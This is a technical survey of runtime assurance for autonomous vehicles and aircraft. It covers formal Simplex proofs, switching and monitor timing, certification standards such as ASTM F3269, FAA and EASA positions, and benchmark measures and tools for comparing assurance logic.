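Engineers can verify the backup, the monitor and the decision logic separately and still build an unsafe system, because each part relies on the others. A proof for the assembled design has to establish four things:

- The backup keeps the system safe from every state in which it may take over.
- The monitor detects danger early enough for the backup to work, allowing for sampling intervals and sensor errors.
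- The switch happens on time, and the plant receives commands from exactly one controller.
- A fault in the untrusted controller cannot stop, delay or corrupt the trusted parts.

A late switch, for example, caused SOTER's simulated drone crashes.

### A machine-checked proof of Simplex

At NASA's Langley Research Center, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, proved a general safety rule for switching designs. They used PVS (Prototype Verification System), software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They write the whole system as a *hybrid program*, a notation that combines discrete decisions with continuous motion:

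((?M; α_τ) ∪ (?¬M; β))*

Here α is the plant's motion under the untrusted controller, β is its motion under the backup, and M is the condition that the monitor checks. The subscript τ means that these checks are at most τ seconds apart. The program runs the untrusted controller if M holds and the backup if it doesn't, and repeats this any number of times.

To prove that the system always keeps a safety property S, engineers must supply a condition G that describes when the backup can take over. They then prove three statements:

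1. The system starts in a safe state, and M or G holds there.
2. If the untrusted controller runs under the monitor from a safe state, the system stays safe, and M or G holds when the run ends.
3. From any state where G holds, the system stays safe however long the backup runs.

These are enough because the untrusted controller can only hand over in a state where M is false. G must then be true, so the backup can keep the system safe. If M later becomes true again, the untrusted controller starts from a safe state and the second statement applies again.

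For the car approaching the barrier, G is the recoverable set, d > v²/(2b). M is the stricter limit that includes a 0.4 s delay, and it equals 51.4 m at 20 m/s. The second statement holds because M allows for 0.4 s of full acceleration, and the third holds because a car braking from G never reaches the barrier. As with SOTER, engineers need only a bound on what the untrusted controller can command.

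Slagel and colleagues' own example is a vehicle that starts from rest and must stop before a line at distance L. It can accelerate or brake at up to A. If it is no more than halfway to the line and no faster than √(AL), the brakes can stop it in time. The monitor has to act earlier than the halfway point because the vehicle may speed up between checks. The printed formula for the switching position subtracts a time from a speed, so it must contain a mistake. Working it out again for a vehicle that only moves forward gives

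s = (√(AL) − Aτ)²/(2A).

With L = 80 m and A = 5 m/s², the vehicle must start braking after 38.0 m if the monitor checks every 0.1 s, and after 32.4 m if it checks every 0.4 s. If it checks every 4 s, s is zero, because the vehicle could go from rest to the halfway point before the next check. Slagel and colleagues report discovering the limit on the sampling interval while working on the proof.

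The example is deliberately simple, and its switching rule is very conservative. Even a vehicle moving at 5 m/s would have to brake 42 m before the line, although it could stop in 2.5 m. The proof covers only the equations that engineers enter. As printed, the backup keeps decelerating after the vehicle has stopped, so the modeled vehicle would reverse away from the line. This doesn't violate the stated property, but it could be dangerous with another car behind.

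### Three proofs for uncrewed aircraft

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues apply the rule to three flight situations. In one, a drone follows another and must keep a minimum distance. The backup slows the follower to the leader's minimum allowed speed. Suppose both fly at 10 to 20 m/s, the follower can slow at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks every half second. In the worst case, the gap shrinks by 5 m before the next check and by another 10 m while the follower slows, so the backup must take over when the gap is at least 15 m above the minimum. The guarantee fails if the leader drops below 10 m/s.

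In the head-on case, the backup moves the drone sideways while it keeps flying forward. The aircraft must be at least D apart either along the route or across it. Moving sideways by D with acceleration A takes √(2D/A) seconds, so the untrusted controller may stay in charge only while the gap exceeds

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)),

where V is the maximum speed of each aircraft. For D = 50 m, A = 4 m/s², V = 15 m/s and τ = 0.5 s, this is 215 m. Control may return once the aircraft have passed each other and are more than D apart.

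For designs that return control to the untrusted controller, the framework adds a fourth statement, that M must hold whenever the backup's own monitor stops the backup. Otherwise, neither controller would be allowed to run in some states. A separate rule concerns whether the untrusted controller ever regains control, but it proves only that *some* run leads back to M, so a backup that usually circled forever could satisfy it.

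The last case keeps a fixed-wing aircraft inside a circular airspace. The untrusted controller may fly the aircraft within an inner circle. The backup takes over in the surrounding ring, turns the aircraft counterclockwise until it faces the center, and then flies straight. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance flown between checks plus twice the turning radius. This comes to about 297 m if the speed is at most 20 m/s in each of the two map directions, the turn rate is 0.2 radians per second, and the monitor checks every half second.

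The backup calculates in advance how long to turn, but the model has no wind, so a real gust could leave the aircraft pointing away from the center when the turn ends. The backup also takes over and returns control at the same boundary, so the proof allows chattering. All three proofs assume that the monitor has the exact state. They establish that the switching logic is correct for the modeled aircraft, but engineers still have to show that the real aircraft behaves like the model.

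### ModelPlex: checking that the model still applies

ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, addresses this problem. Like the NASA framework, it uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for proving properties of hybrid programs. In the NASA framework, engineers propose a monitor condition and then prove that it works. With ModelPlex, they first prove that a model is safe, and the method then derives the monitor from the model and produces a proof that the monitor is correct.

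The derived monitor tests whether the model allows the change from one state to the next. It can test a controller's decision before the plant carries it out, or the plant's motion afterward. If the test fails, the safety proof may no longer apply, and the system should switch to a fallback.

Suppose the model uses a braking deceleration of 5 m/s², but the road is wet and allows only 3. After one second of braking from 20 m/s, the car is travelling at 17 m/s instead of the predicted 15, so the monitor detects the mismatch. This is an advantage over a monitor that checks only distance and speed. But if the car waited to brake until the last point at which it could stop on a dry road, it is already too close to stop in time. Engineers still need a model that is pessimistic enough for the conditions, or a way to measure grip before an emergency.

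### When two safe modules demand opposite actions

A vehicle may need several RTA modules, and proving each one safe on its own does not show that they are safe together. Suppose a drone is flying level at 10 m/s and an altitude of 50 m toward a ridge, where another aircraft will cross its path. A terrain module requires an altitude of at least 60 m at the ridge to clear it, while a traffic module requires at most 40 m there to avoid the other aircraft. The drone can climb or descend at 2 m/s, so either change takes five seconds. Each module can therefore wait until the drone is 50 m from the ridge, when one commands a climb and the other a descent.

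Both modules work as designed. The drone is in both the terrain module's recoverable set R₁ and the traffic module's recoverable set R₂. But the climb takes it out of R₂ and the descent takes it out of R₁, so neither backup keeps it in both sets.

#### Priorities

The simplest remedy is to decide in advance which module takes priority. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) requires an arbitrator when several monitors may give conflicting recommendations, so that exactly one source controls the output. It suggests choosing the backup with the lowest-risk outcome. This makes the response predictable, but it doesn't protect the drone from the hazard that the overruled module was handling.

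Choosing the order of mitigation actions is also difficult. In *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, Neogi, Young and Dill warn against simply picking the action that reduces total risk the most, because it may leave a fatal hazard in place when another action would have made that hazard nonfatal.

Their own small drone has a module called Safeguard that warns when the drone is about to cross a boundary, and another that estimates risks from the battery, the wind and people nearby. Safeguard has priority because engineers developed it to the highest assurance level on board. On an early warning, the drone holds its position while the pilot decides, and on an urgent alert it lands immediately. The printed logic doesn't cover the case where people are standing below when the urgent alert comes. The pilot can override the landing, but only while the radio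 link works. Safeguard's assurance level is a reason to trust its warnings, but it doesn't show whether crossing the boundary would do more harm than landing on people.

#### A joint recoverable set

A stronger remedy is a single backup for both hazards, the approach that Singletary and colleagues take to conflicting constraints. Its recoverable set must exclude both unsafe sets. If the drone can hover safely before it reaches the ridge, the backup can stop the drone there. At a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², stopping takes 20 m, so the joint backup can wait longer than either of the original modules. Where no single maneuver handles both hazards, the monitor must keep the drone from entering the conflict. The joint calculation has to include every hazard's state variables, so it can require much more computation.

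#### Contracts between modules

*Assume-guarantee contracts* let engineers write a separate proof for each module. Each contract specifies what a module assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold, and engineers check that the guarantees of some modules meet the assumptions of others.

Suppose one RTA module controls the car's brakes and another its steering. The tires can provide a total acceleration of 5 m/s² in any direction. If the steering module uses 3 m/s² to stay in the lane, √(5² − 3²) = 4 m/s² remains for braking. At 20 m/s, this increases the stopping distance from 40 m to 50 m. A suitable contract would have the steering module guarantee that it never uses more than 3 m/s² and let the braking module assume that only 4 m/s² is available.

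ASTM allows designers to combine several RTA systems if their outputs are independent, meaning that no two of them output the same data. Brakes and steering share the same limited tire grip, even though they appear to meet this condition. Designers therefore need to check how the systems interact through the plant as well as through the software.

In a 2014 project funded by the US Air Force, Barron Associates proposed contracts for each level of an aircraft's control system. The innermost level guarantees that the aircraft remains stable and follows guidance commands if those commands are valid. The guidance level relies on this to guarantee that the aircraft follows its path safely. The contracts also define what the monitor checks. Barron Associates had not yet written the contract for mission planning, where decisions are discrete and harder to combine with the physics. Slagel and colleagues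 also leave systems made of several Simplex designs to future work because their framework does not yet model components that run at the same time.

Contracts are also necessary between vehicles. The head-on proof assumes that the other aircraft flies straight. If both aircraft run the same module and move to their own right, they separate, but if one moves right and the other left, they stay on a collision course even though each module is safe under its own assumptions.

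### Timing and isolation

A proof that assumes a check every 0.1 s needs evidence that the computer can keep to that schedule. The *worst-case execution time* is an upper bound on a program's running time on particular hardware. To find it, engineers need to analyze the possible paths through the program and the processor that runs it, because even after many measured runs, a slower one might still occur.

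They must also add the time that the program spends waiting. Suppose the monitor needs up to C milliseconds, and higher-priority tasks can interrupt it. If task j takes up to Cⱼ milliseconds and runs every Tⱼ milliseconds, the response time R is the smallest solution of

R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉Cⱼ.

A monitor that needs 8 ms of processor time can take 16 ms to finish if one higher-priority task runs for 4 ms every 10 ms, because that task may interrupt the monitor twice.

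Suppose a planning program blocks the braking routine for 0.5 s on top of the usual 0.4 s delay. The safe limit at 20 m/s rises from 51.4 m to 66.3 m. If the monitor still uses 51.4 m, the car could hit the barrier at 12.2 m/s (44 km/h). Giving the monitor a higher priority than the planner prevents this failure, but on a processor with several cores, a planner on one core can still slow a monitor on another by overloading the memory they share. Engineers can reserve memory and processor time for the trusted programs, or run them on separate hardware.

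Separate hardware doesn't help if the same event disables both computers. Brat and Pai therefore recommend that conditions causing the untrusted function to fail not also disable the monitor or the backup. Extra copies of a monitor protect against a broken chip but not against a mistake in the monitor's code, which every copy shares. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, notes that such shared software faults are the main common-cause concern in digital nuclear controls, and that the established defense is using different designs.

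The monitoring functions on Neogi and colleagues' drone are only partly isolated from its commercial autopilot. They run independently of the autopilot, so a crash there need not stop them, but to land or hover they must send it a command. They first check that the autopilot reports the requested mode as available, which helps if the autopilot can detect its own fault. If the autopilot accepts the command and then fails to carry it out, the monitoring functions can't land the drone themselves.

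### The certification argument

Aviation developers assign each function a *design assurance level* according to how much harm its failure could do. The levels run from A, for potentially catastrophic failures, to E, for failures with no effect on safety. A higher level requires more rigorous evidence. The argument for RTA is that the monitor, the switch and the backup can meet the level the function requires, so the untrusted controller needs less evidence.

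In *ASTM F3269*, a paper by people who worked on the standard, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues give the example of a function that requires level A, so the RTA components must also meet level A. Developers can get partial credit for existing evidence about the untrusted controller. Neogi and colleagues require the monitor to have a higher assurance level than the system it watches. The two requirements are compatible if, for instance, the untrusted controller has reached only level C.

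The safety argument depends heavily on the RTA components failing independently of the untrusted controller. Suppose the controller would cause an accident once every 1,000 flight hours if nothing intervened. To reduce this to once in a billion hours, the RTA components may fail in at most one in a million of these emergencies. If 1% of the emergencies also disable the monitor because of a shared power supply, the accident rate rises to about one in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the target. Testing is also a slow way to establish such small probabilities, because engineers would need about three million independent emergencies without a failure to be 95% confident that the RTA components fail less than once in a million.

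#### How hard the trusted parts are to assure

Neogi and colleagues list conditions under which runtime monitoring is useful. Engineers must be able to state the safety property clearly, build an independent monitor that barely affects the system, show that the monitor checks the property correctly, and assure the monitor by conventional means.

To compare designs, they propose *assurance efficacy*, the reduction in operational risk that a response achieves for a particular hazard. They also want the comparison to reflect how difficult each design is to assure, since one simple response to one hazard may be preferable to several responses with complicated logic for choosing between them. They treat the comparison as mainly qualitative, because risk figures for systems that haven't been built are hard to validate. They also warn that responses that make an accident less likely may not be comparable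 on a single scale with those that make it less severe.

Their test program gives some idea of the work involved. They identified more than 90,000 possible test cases for the small drone's onboard software. Of these, 472 were relevant failure cases, and 92 remained after they removed duplicates. They tested all 92 with flight logs and a simulator, fixed the design errors they found, and retested them all. This amount of testing is manageable, but it relies on having chosen the right 92 cases, and it doesn't measure how often the software would fail in flight.

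#### What F3269 and NASA ask for

The current edition of ASTM's standard is F3269-21, which ASTM approved in July 2021 and published that November. ASTM lists it as active, and GlobalSpec's catalog lists it as the most current edition. It replaced the 2017 edition and applies mainly to uncrewed aircraft.

Designers must determine the *coverage* of their RTA system. If D_M contains all operating points where at least one monitor works and D_R contains all those where at least one backup works, the coverage is

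D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_R.

For example, a car whose monitor works only in daylight and whose backup works only on dry roads is covered only in daylight on dry roads. Designers must not use the RTA system outside these conditions.

The formula alone is too permissive. It counts a point as covered if one monitor can detect an engine fault there and an unrelated backup can avoid terrain there, even if no backup can handle the engine fault. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the stricter condition needed, that a monitor can trigger a *suitable* backup at each point.

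The standard also requires designers to calculate all delays from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent dangerous jumps in the commands when control switches, and detect failures of the RTA components. But it only recommends preventing chattering, limiting false alarms and partitioning the software, and it doesn't cover integrating the hardware and software. A design could therefore meet the requirements and still need separate evidence that the untrusted software can't slow the monitor.

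The NASA recommendations by Brat and Pai, which are preliminary guidance and not rules, cover some of these gaps. Under these recommendations, the backup should be correct and safe from any viable state in which the monitor might trigger it, and developers should check that the operating conditions they assumed match the real ones. For the car, this would mean checking whether the road is ever wet. If possible, the system should also monitor the assumptions of its safety argument during operation.

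#### What regulators accept

As of July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not adopted RTA as a general solution for learned systems. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published that month, lists RTA as a research topic and doesn't mention F3269. Applicants agree with the agency on criteria for each project, starting with less critical functions. An FAA specialist helped write F3269 and contributed an example of a learned autopilot with the human pilot as a second backup, but this does not amount to FAA approval.

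According to the roadmap, existing regulations should be adequate for networks that stay fixed after training, although developers will need new methods to show compliance. It describes systems that keep learning in flight as a longer-term research problem. An RTA safety proof could cover both, since it assumes little about the untrusted controller, but an applicant shouldn't expect the FAA to treat them alike.

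*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research from 2021 to 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify learned systems confidently. According to *GURU*, the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still developing a joint standard for learned components in November 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also still writing its rules. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of its technical guidance, extended to cover reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, in June 2026. EASA (2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference, describes both proposals but doesn't mention RTA. In the paper, EASA asks for evidence about the learned system itself, including its training data, its performance in unusual conditions and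 how operators will monitor it after deployment. An applicant in Europe should therefore expect to supply such evidence even with a verified backup.

RTA may have an easier route to approval in low-risk drone operations, where EASA bases its requirements on the risk of the particular flight. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo aircraft designed to fly over unpopulated areas. If it leaves its permitted area, the RTA system ends the flight before it can reach people. This makes the case for approval easier because the backup only has to bring the aircraft down where nobody is likely to be hurt.

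A competing approach is to assure the network directly. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* develops such an argument for the most demanding assurance level, based on showing that the system has the right purpose, fulfills it correctly and has no unacceptable side effects. According to the paper, the approach needs further work. The two approaches can support each other, since evidence about the network reduces how often the backup has to act.

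### Does RTA only move the difficulty?

Critics can object that runtime assurance only moves the hard problem to the backup and the sensors. The FAA roadmap includes part of this objection as a question: if the backup can guarantee safety, why isn't it the main controller?

Advocates of runtime assurance usually argue that staying safe is often much easier than completing the mission. For example, a backup controller that only brakes can protect a car, even though it could never drive the car to its destination. The monitor may also need less information than the planner, as in Perception Simplex, whose obstacle detector does not classify the obstacles it finds. The safety proof can remain valid when developers retrain the main controller, so they can reuse the work done on the trusted parts across many versions.

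These answers work only if a simple safe action exists and a simple sensor can detect when it is needed. A passenger aircraft over the ocean can't stop, so its backup may have to navigate for hours around weather and traffic and then land, perhaps with a damaged engine. A drone looking for an emergency landing site in a city has to recognize people, which may require the same kind of learned perception that RTA was supposed to guard against. In such cases the objection is largely right, because the trusted part becomes almost as hard to verify as the controller it protects.

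## Measures and software frameworks for comparing assurance logic

Proving that two designs are safe under the same assumptions doesn't show which one interferes less or how each behaves when the assumptions fail. Engineers find that out by running both designs on the same problems. The choice of measure matters because a rule that keeps the car parked would score perfectly on several of the usual ones.

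### Measuring safety

The *violation rate* is the share of runs in which the system enters the unsafe set. It can be low because the system did very little. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested learned robot-arm controllers on household tasks. Before any training on those tasks, the controllers seemed safe in 78–83% of runs. But in many runs the robot never touched the objects, and when it did, it broke a safety rule 30–54% of the time.

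The overall rate can hide progress for the same reason. After training, one controller handled the objects in 84% of runs, up from 41%, and violations in those runs fell from 54% to 21%. The overall violation rate, which is the product of these two figures, fell only from 22% to 18%. In runtime assurance, the equivalent precaution is to count separately the runs in which the untrusted controller alone would have caused an accident.

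A per-run violation rate also treats one brief lapse the same as a long or repeated violation, as *SafeManip* (2026) points out. That benchmark mainly counts violations per safety-critical event and also reports how many of the expected kinds of event occurred.

*Distance to the unsafe set* measures how close the system came to a violation, but it doesn't account for speed. Suppose a car can brake at up to 5 m/s². It is safe when parked 1 m from a barrier, but it will hit the barrier if it is 30 m away and approaching at 20 m/s. The distance left after full braking is d − v²/(2b), where d is the current distance, v is the speed and b is the maximum deceleration. This measure ranks the two cases correctly, at 1 m and −10 m. Averaging the smallest distance from each run can also make a single failed run hard to see.

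*Time to collision* is the time left before a collision if every vehicle continues its present motion. It accounts for speed but not braking ability. A car is two seconds from a stationary obstacle when it is 20 m away at 10 m/s, 40 m away at 20 m/s, or 60 m away at 30 m/s. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it stops with 10 m to spare in the first case, needs the whole distance in the second, and is 30 m short in the third. The measure also fails when a car follows 1 m behind a truck at the same speed, because the time to collision is infinite until the truck brakes.

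### Measuring interference

Utilization depends on how much of the run is difficult. If a rule brakes unnecessarily for all five seconds that a car spends near the barrier, its utilization is 95% on a 100-second drive and 50% on a ten-second one. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem in one of their tests by mapping the states in which each filter leaves the untrusted command alone. The map doesn't depend on the length of the run, but it weights states the vehicle never visits the same as those it visits constantly.

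An operator may want to maximize something other than utilization. Miller and colleagues treat utilization as one possible reward, alongside time spent in a target region or fuel saved.

The *number of switches* reveals chattering, but a low count can be misleading because a design that hands control to the backup permanently after ten seconds switches only once. A high count also doesn't necessarily mean that the monitor is too cautious. In the driving study described below, a monitor that looked one step ahead triggered the fallback 16.8 times per run and completed 52% of missions. With a four-step lookahead, it triggered the fallback only 5.2 times per run and completed 72%, because it acted before the situation became difficult.

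For correcting filters, engineers usually measure the *size of command changes*,

‖u_actual − u_untrusted‖,

averaged over the run. When a command has several parts, the result depends on their units. Suppose a filter changes acceleration by 3 m/s² and steering by 0.1 radians. The combined change is √(3² + 0.1²) = 3.0, so the steering hardly counts. In degrees, the same steering change is 5.7, and the total becomes 6.5. Dividing each part by its permitted range removes this effect. Even then, a small average may come from a filter that does nothing until the last moment and then brakes hard.

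### Measuring decision time

An average decision time can hide the delays that matter most. *RyBench* (Dündar and Ulus, 2026) measured the time from an event's publication to the monitor's verdict. For one requirement, the MonPoly monitor had a median time of 23 µs when events came through the computer's network software, but 1% of verdicts took longer than 1.6 ms, about 70 times the median. In a car that runs ten checks a second, 1% means six slow checks a minute. Such delays would be harmless in that car, but the same ratio would be serious for a monitor that normally takes half a control cycle to reach a verdict.

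The measured time also includes moving data, which accounted for most of the total. When Dündar and Ulus replaced MonPoly with a dummy program that answered immediately, the median fell only from 23 µs to about 17 µs, so a faster monitoring algorithm would have saved little.

Designs also differ in when they do their computing. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) recommends separating the computation needed to build a safety certificate from the computation needed to use it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does most of its computing in advance, while a predictive safety filter plans a trajectory in every cycle. A table of onboard times alone would make Hamilton-Jacobi reachability appear to need almost no computation.

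### Measuring task completion

*Task completion* is the share of runs that reach the goal. It exposes designs that stay safe by doing nothing, but it also counts runs that reached the goal unsafely. Peng and colleagues found violations in 6–21% of successful runs, and two controllers with almost the same success rate had violation rates six percentage points apart. A better measure is therefore the share of runs that were both safe and successful. After training, that share was only 7.5–29.8%, even though the controllers handled the objects without a violation in 51–72% of runs.

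### RTAEval

Comparing designs by these measures takes a lot of programming if researchers build each test from scratch. *RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of Python tools for running different decision logics in the same scenario.

To specify a scenario, the user supplies a vehicle, its untrusted and backup controllers, the unsafe sets, the starting conditions and the length of the run. The vehicle needs a `step` function, which takes the name of the active controller and returns the vehicle's next state. An unsafe set can be a point, a ball, a box or a polytope (a shape with flat sides). It can also move, for example by staying centered on another vehicle.

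The decision logic is a single function, RTALogic, which takes the states of the vehicles and unsafe sets and returns the name of the controller that should act next. Another function, RTASwitch, calls RTALogic, times it and saves the data. To test a different rule, researchers replace only RTALogic.

RTAEval logs each vehicle's state and active controller over time, the definition of each unsafe set, and the time taken by each decision. From these it calculates:

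- the average, shortest and longest decision time;
- the distance to unsafe sets and to other vehicles;
- the time to collision;
- the share of time each controller was in charge;
- the number of switches.

Users can also go back to any moment in a run to see what led to a bad result. Larger simulators such as CARLA can replace the built-in one if they provide data in the same format.

#### Three scenarios

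In the cruise-control scenario, a car follows a leader driving at constant speed, and the unsafe set is a zone around the leader. The untrusted controller applies full acceleration when the gap is larger than the target and full braking otherwise. The backup adjusts the car's acceleration in proportion to the errors in position and speed. The run lasts ten seconds.

The second scenario uses Dubins vehicles, which are simple models of cars or aircraft that move forward and turn. They follow a leader for 20 seconds and must avoid the leader and a building. The untrusted controller accelerates, while the backup slows down. The ground-collision scenario extends this model to three dimensions, lasts 40 seconds, and replaces the building with the ground as an unsafe set. Its backup makes the aircraft slow down and pull up.

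The developers tested two decision logics. One simulates the vehicle's future path and switches to the backup if the path enters an unsafe set. The other computes reachable sets, which cover all possible paths, and switches if they overlap an unsafe set. The table shows the average time per decision.

| Scenario | Vehicles using the logic | Simulation | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 1 | 0.07 ms | 1.71 ms |
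| Cruise control | 5 | 0.16 ms | 5.96 ms |
| Dubins | 1 | 4.99 ms | 37.10 ms |
| Dubins | 3 | 11.84 ms | 58.83 ms |
| Dubins | 10 | 49.77 ms | 114.08 ms |
| Ground collision | 1 | 6.08 ms | 47.65 ms |
| Ground collision | 3 | 17.84 ms | 71.11 ms |

The published table lists one vehicle in the last row, but the total running time fits three.

The simulation advances in steps of 50 ms. With ten Dubins vehicles, the simulation-based logic takes on average only 0.2 ms less than this to make a decision for one vehicle, so ordinary variation would make some decisions late. The reachability-based logic takes more than twice the available time per vehicle. A run simulates 20 seconds of flight in 400 steps, so ten vehicles make 4,000 decisions. With the faster logic, these decisions take 199 seconds, almost the whole running time of 204 seconds. One computer serving all ten vehicles would therefore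 need about half a second for every 50 ms of flight.

#### What RTAEval leaves out

The timings don't show which logic is safer. Both are lookahead rules that check only the untrusted controller's path, so neither guarantees safety.

The vehicles in the built-in simulator also don't move while the logic is computing, so a rule that takes 114 ms gets the same safety results as an otherwise identical rule that takes 1 ms. A real car at 20 m/s would travel 2.3 m during the slower decision. Researchers can correct for this by continuing to apply the previous command until the measured decision time has passed.

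RTALogic returns the name of a controller, so it cannot return a corrected command. *RTAEval* suggests extending the tools to filters that correct commands in future work. That version would also have to log how much the filter changes commands. The standard summary does not measure task completion.

There is little sign that other researchers have built on RTAEval. They have since tended to write their own tests, as Kim and colleagues did for their comparison of backup-based filters.

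### A common interface for switches and filters

A year before RTAEval, a framework from the US Air Force Research Laboratory already covered correcting filters as well as switching designs. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) includes both by defining an RTA module as anything that receives a state and a desired command and returns a safe command.

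The user writes the safety constraints, the equations of motion and, if needed, a backup controller. The framework can then build a switching design or a control barrier function (CBF) filter. Each comes in two versions, one that uses an explicit formula for the safe set and one that simulates the backup controller. Researchers can therefore compare four designs without rewriting the problem.

The derivatives that CBF filters need are slow and error-prone to work out by hand, particularly if the filter simulates the backup, so the framework uses JAX, a Python library that calculates exact derivatives from program code.

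In a demonstration, five spacecraft inspected a sixth, and each of the five had its own filter and ten constraints. They had to avoid colliding with the target or each other, slow down as they approached the target, keep their sensors from pointing at the sun, and stay below a speed limit in each direction. The main controllers were deliberately aggressive, but the filters enforced all the constraints for 2,000 simulated seconds. Each simulation took an average of 1.43 seconds on a laptop. With five filters and one decision per second, this is about 0.14 ms per decision, including the time spent on the rest of the simulation.

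The filters used the same equations as the simulator, so the test shows that the software works but not how well it performs when the model is wrong. Ravaioli and colleagues also ran a version in which the framework derived one collision constraint automatically. This version kept the spacecraft apart, but deriving the constraint this way doesn't guarantee that a safe command always exists.

#### Tasks for learned controllers

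The laboratory also provides tasks for training the untrusted controller. Its *safe-autonomy-sims* package, listed on PyPI, contains spacecraft docking and inspection problems designed to work with the RTA software. In the docking task, a spacecraft must get close to its target while keeping a safe relative speed. In the inspection task, it must view points on the target's surface, and only sunlit points count.

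Shared tasks matter because small differences in the rewards or available actions can drastically change a task's difficulty, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems* (2022). If two research groups train controllers on slightly different docking problems, their results may differ for reasons unrelated to runtime assurance.

### Driving safely and still failing the mission

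Most of these tests concern physical safety. In June 2026, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* added tasks that a car can fail without a collision. The car must pass through required checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas, and reach its goal before a fuel budget runs out.

The study extends highway-env, a driving simulator, by adding faults to the planner's high-level commands. A faulty command might send the car past a checkpoint, into a restricted area, or along a route that uses up the budget. Some faults persist, while others partly recover. The proposed monitor predicts the car's position and mission progress four steps ahead. If either prediction is unacceptable, the car slows down and follows its lane instead. The study compares this monitor with five alternatives over 108 runs each, using three checkpoint layouts and three random seeds.

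| Design | Missions completed | Runs entering a restricted area | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runtime assurance | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Mission check, present state only | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Driving-safety prediction only | 48% | 31% | 2.8 |
| ORCA collision avoidance | 40% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Simplex for driving safety | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Mission and driving-safety prediction | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

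The poor results of ORCA and Simplex are unsurprising because neither received any information about the mission. The two partial monitors are more informative because they show that the gain came from combining mission rules with prediction. Checking mission rules without prediction achieved nothing, and predicting driving safety without mission rules achieved little.

A smaller test used a neural network already trained to drive on highways. It completed 28% of 36 missions by itself, 25% with Simplex and 75% with the mission monitor, so the monitor's benefit doesn't depend on the original rule-based planner.

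The study examines 30 missions that failed despite the new monitor. In 24 of them, the car violated a driving-safety limit, and in all 30 the fallback had taken over before the failure. A better fallback would therefore probably help more than a better detector. The study doesn't report a collision rate for each design, so it doesn't show how many of the other designs' failures involved no collision.

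The Simplex baseline took 12.2 ms of computing time per step, and the new monitor took 0.08 ms. Simplex doesn't inherently need 150 times as much computing, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers adapted it.

### How to run a fair comparison

A fair test changes the decision logic and keeps everything else the same:

1. Choose the unsafe set, the task and the measures before running anything.
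2. Give every design the same plant, untrusted controller, backup, sensors and model of the plant.
3. Tune each design on one set of runs, with the same effort for each, and test it on another.
4. Use the same starting states and random seeds for all designs.
5. Inject the same faults.
6. Repeat the test with deliberate errors in the model, and with realistic sensor noise and delays.
7. Include the untrusted controller alone and the backup alone as reference points.

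The starting states need checking, because no decision logic can keep a vehicle safe if it starts outside the recoverable set. In RTAEval's printed cruise-control code, the follower starts 5 units behind the leader, but the unsafe zone appears to have a radius of 7, in which case the run begins with a violation. Starting states near the edge of the recoverable set are the most useful, since almost any rule works when the vehicle starts far inside it.

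The same fault may be more dangerous for one design than for another. If a fault begins five seconds into the run, one design may have already slowed the car at a safe distance from the barrier, while another has let it get close. Triggering the fault at a fixed place, as the mission study does near checkpoints and restricted areas, makes the test more similar across designs. Both kinds of trigger are worth testing.

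Researchers can use recorded data to compare monitors, but not complete designs. RyBench, for example, can replay the same stream of events to several monitors. But once a backup controller brakes, the car's later sensor readings will differ from those in the recording, so comparing decision logics requires a simulator or a real vehicle that responds to the controller's commands.

#### Why the model should be wrong

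Suppose rule A uses the car's 51.4 m switching limit at 20 m/s, which assumes braking at 5 m/s² and the usual 0.4 s delay. Rule B assumes braking at only 4.5 m/s² and switches at 56.2 m. If the simulated brakes deliver exactly 5 m/s², neither rule causes a collision, and rule A ranks higher because it leaves the untrusted controller in control for longer. If they deliver 4.5 m/s², the car can hit the barrier at 6.6 m/s (24 km/h) under rule A but still stops in time under rule B.

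A test with a perfect model favors the design with the smallest margin. It is better to vary the model's error in steps, for example with brakes at 100%, 90%, 80% and 60% of their assumed strength, and report where each design starts to fail. Changing one condition at a time makes the cause of a failure easier to find. Peng and colleagues do this by varying the objects' appearance, their location, the wording of the instruction or the background while keeping the safety rules fixed.

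#### Comparing at the same level of safety

Any design can gain utilization by accepting more risk, so comparing designs on a single pair of risk and utilization figures rarely shows which is better. One solution is to tune all the designs to the same risk and compare how much they interfere. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) does this for filters that evaluate actions using a neural network's internal features. It sets an acceptable rate of approved hazardous actions and measures the share of safe actions that each filter rejects. At a 2% rate, a filter using one set of features mostly rejected 26–34% of safe actions, depending on the calibration data, while one using features chosen for safety rejected 14–18%.

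### How many runs are enough

If a design completes n independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate p could still be well above zero. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper limit,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a design passes all 100 runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 2.95%. A design that fails at that rate, about once in 34 runs, would still pass all 100 about one time in twenty.

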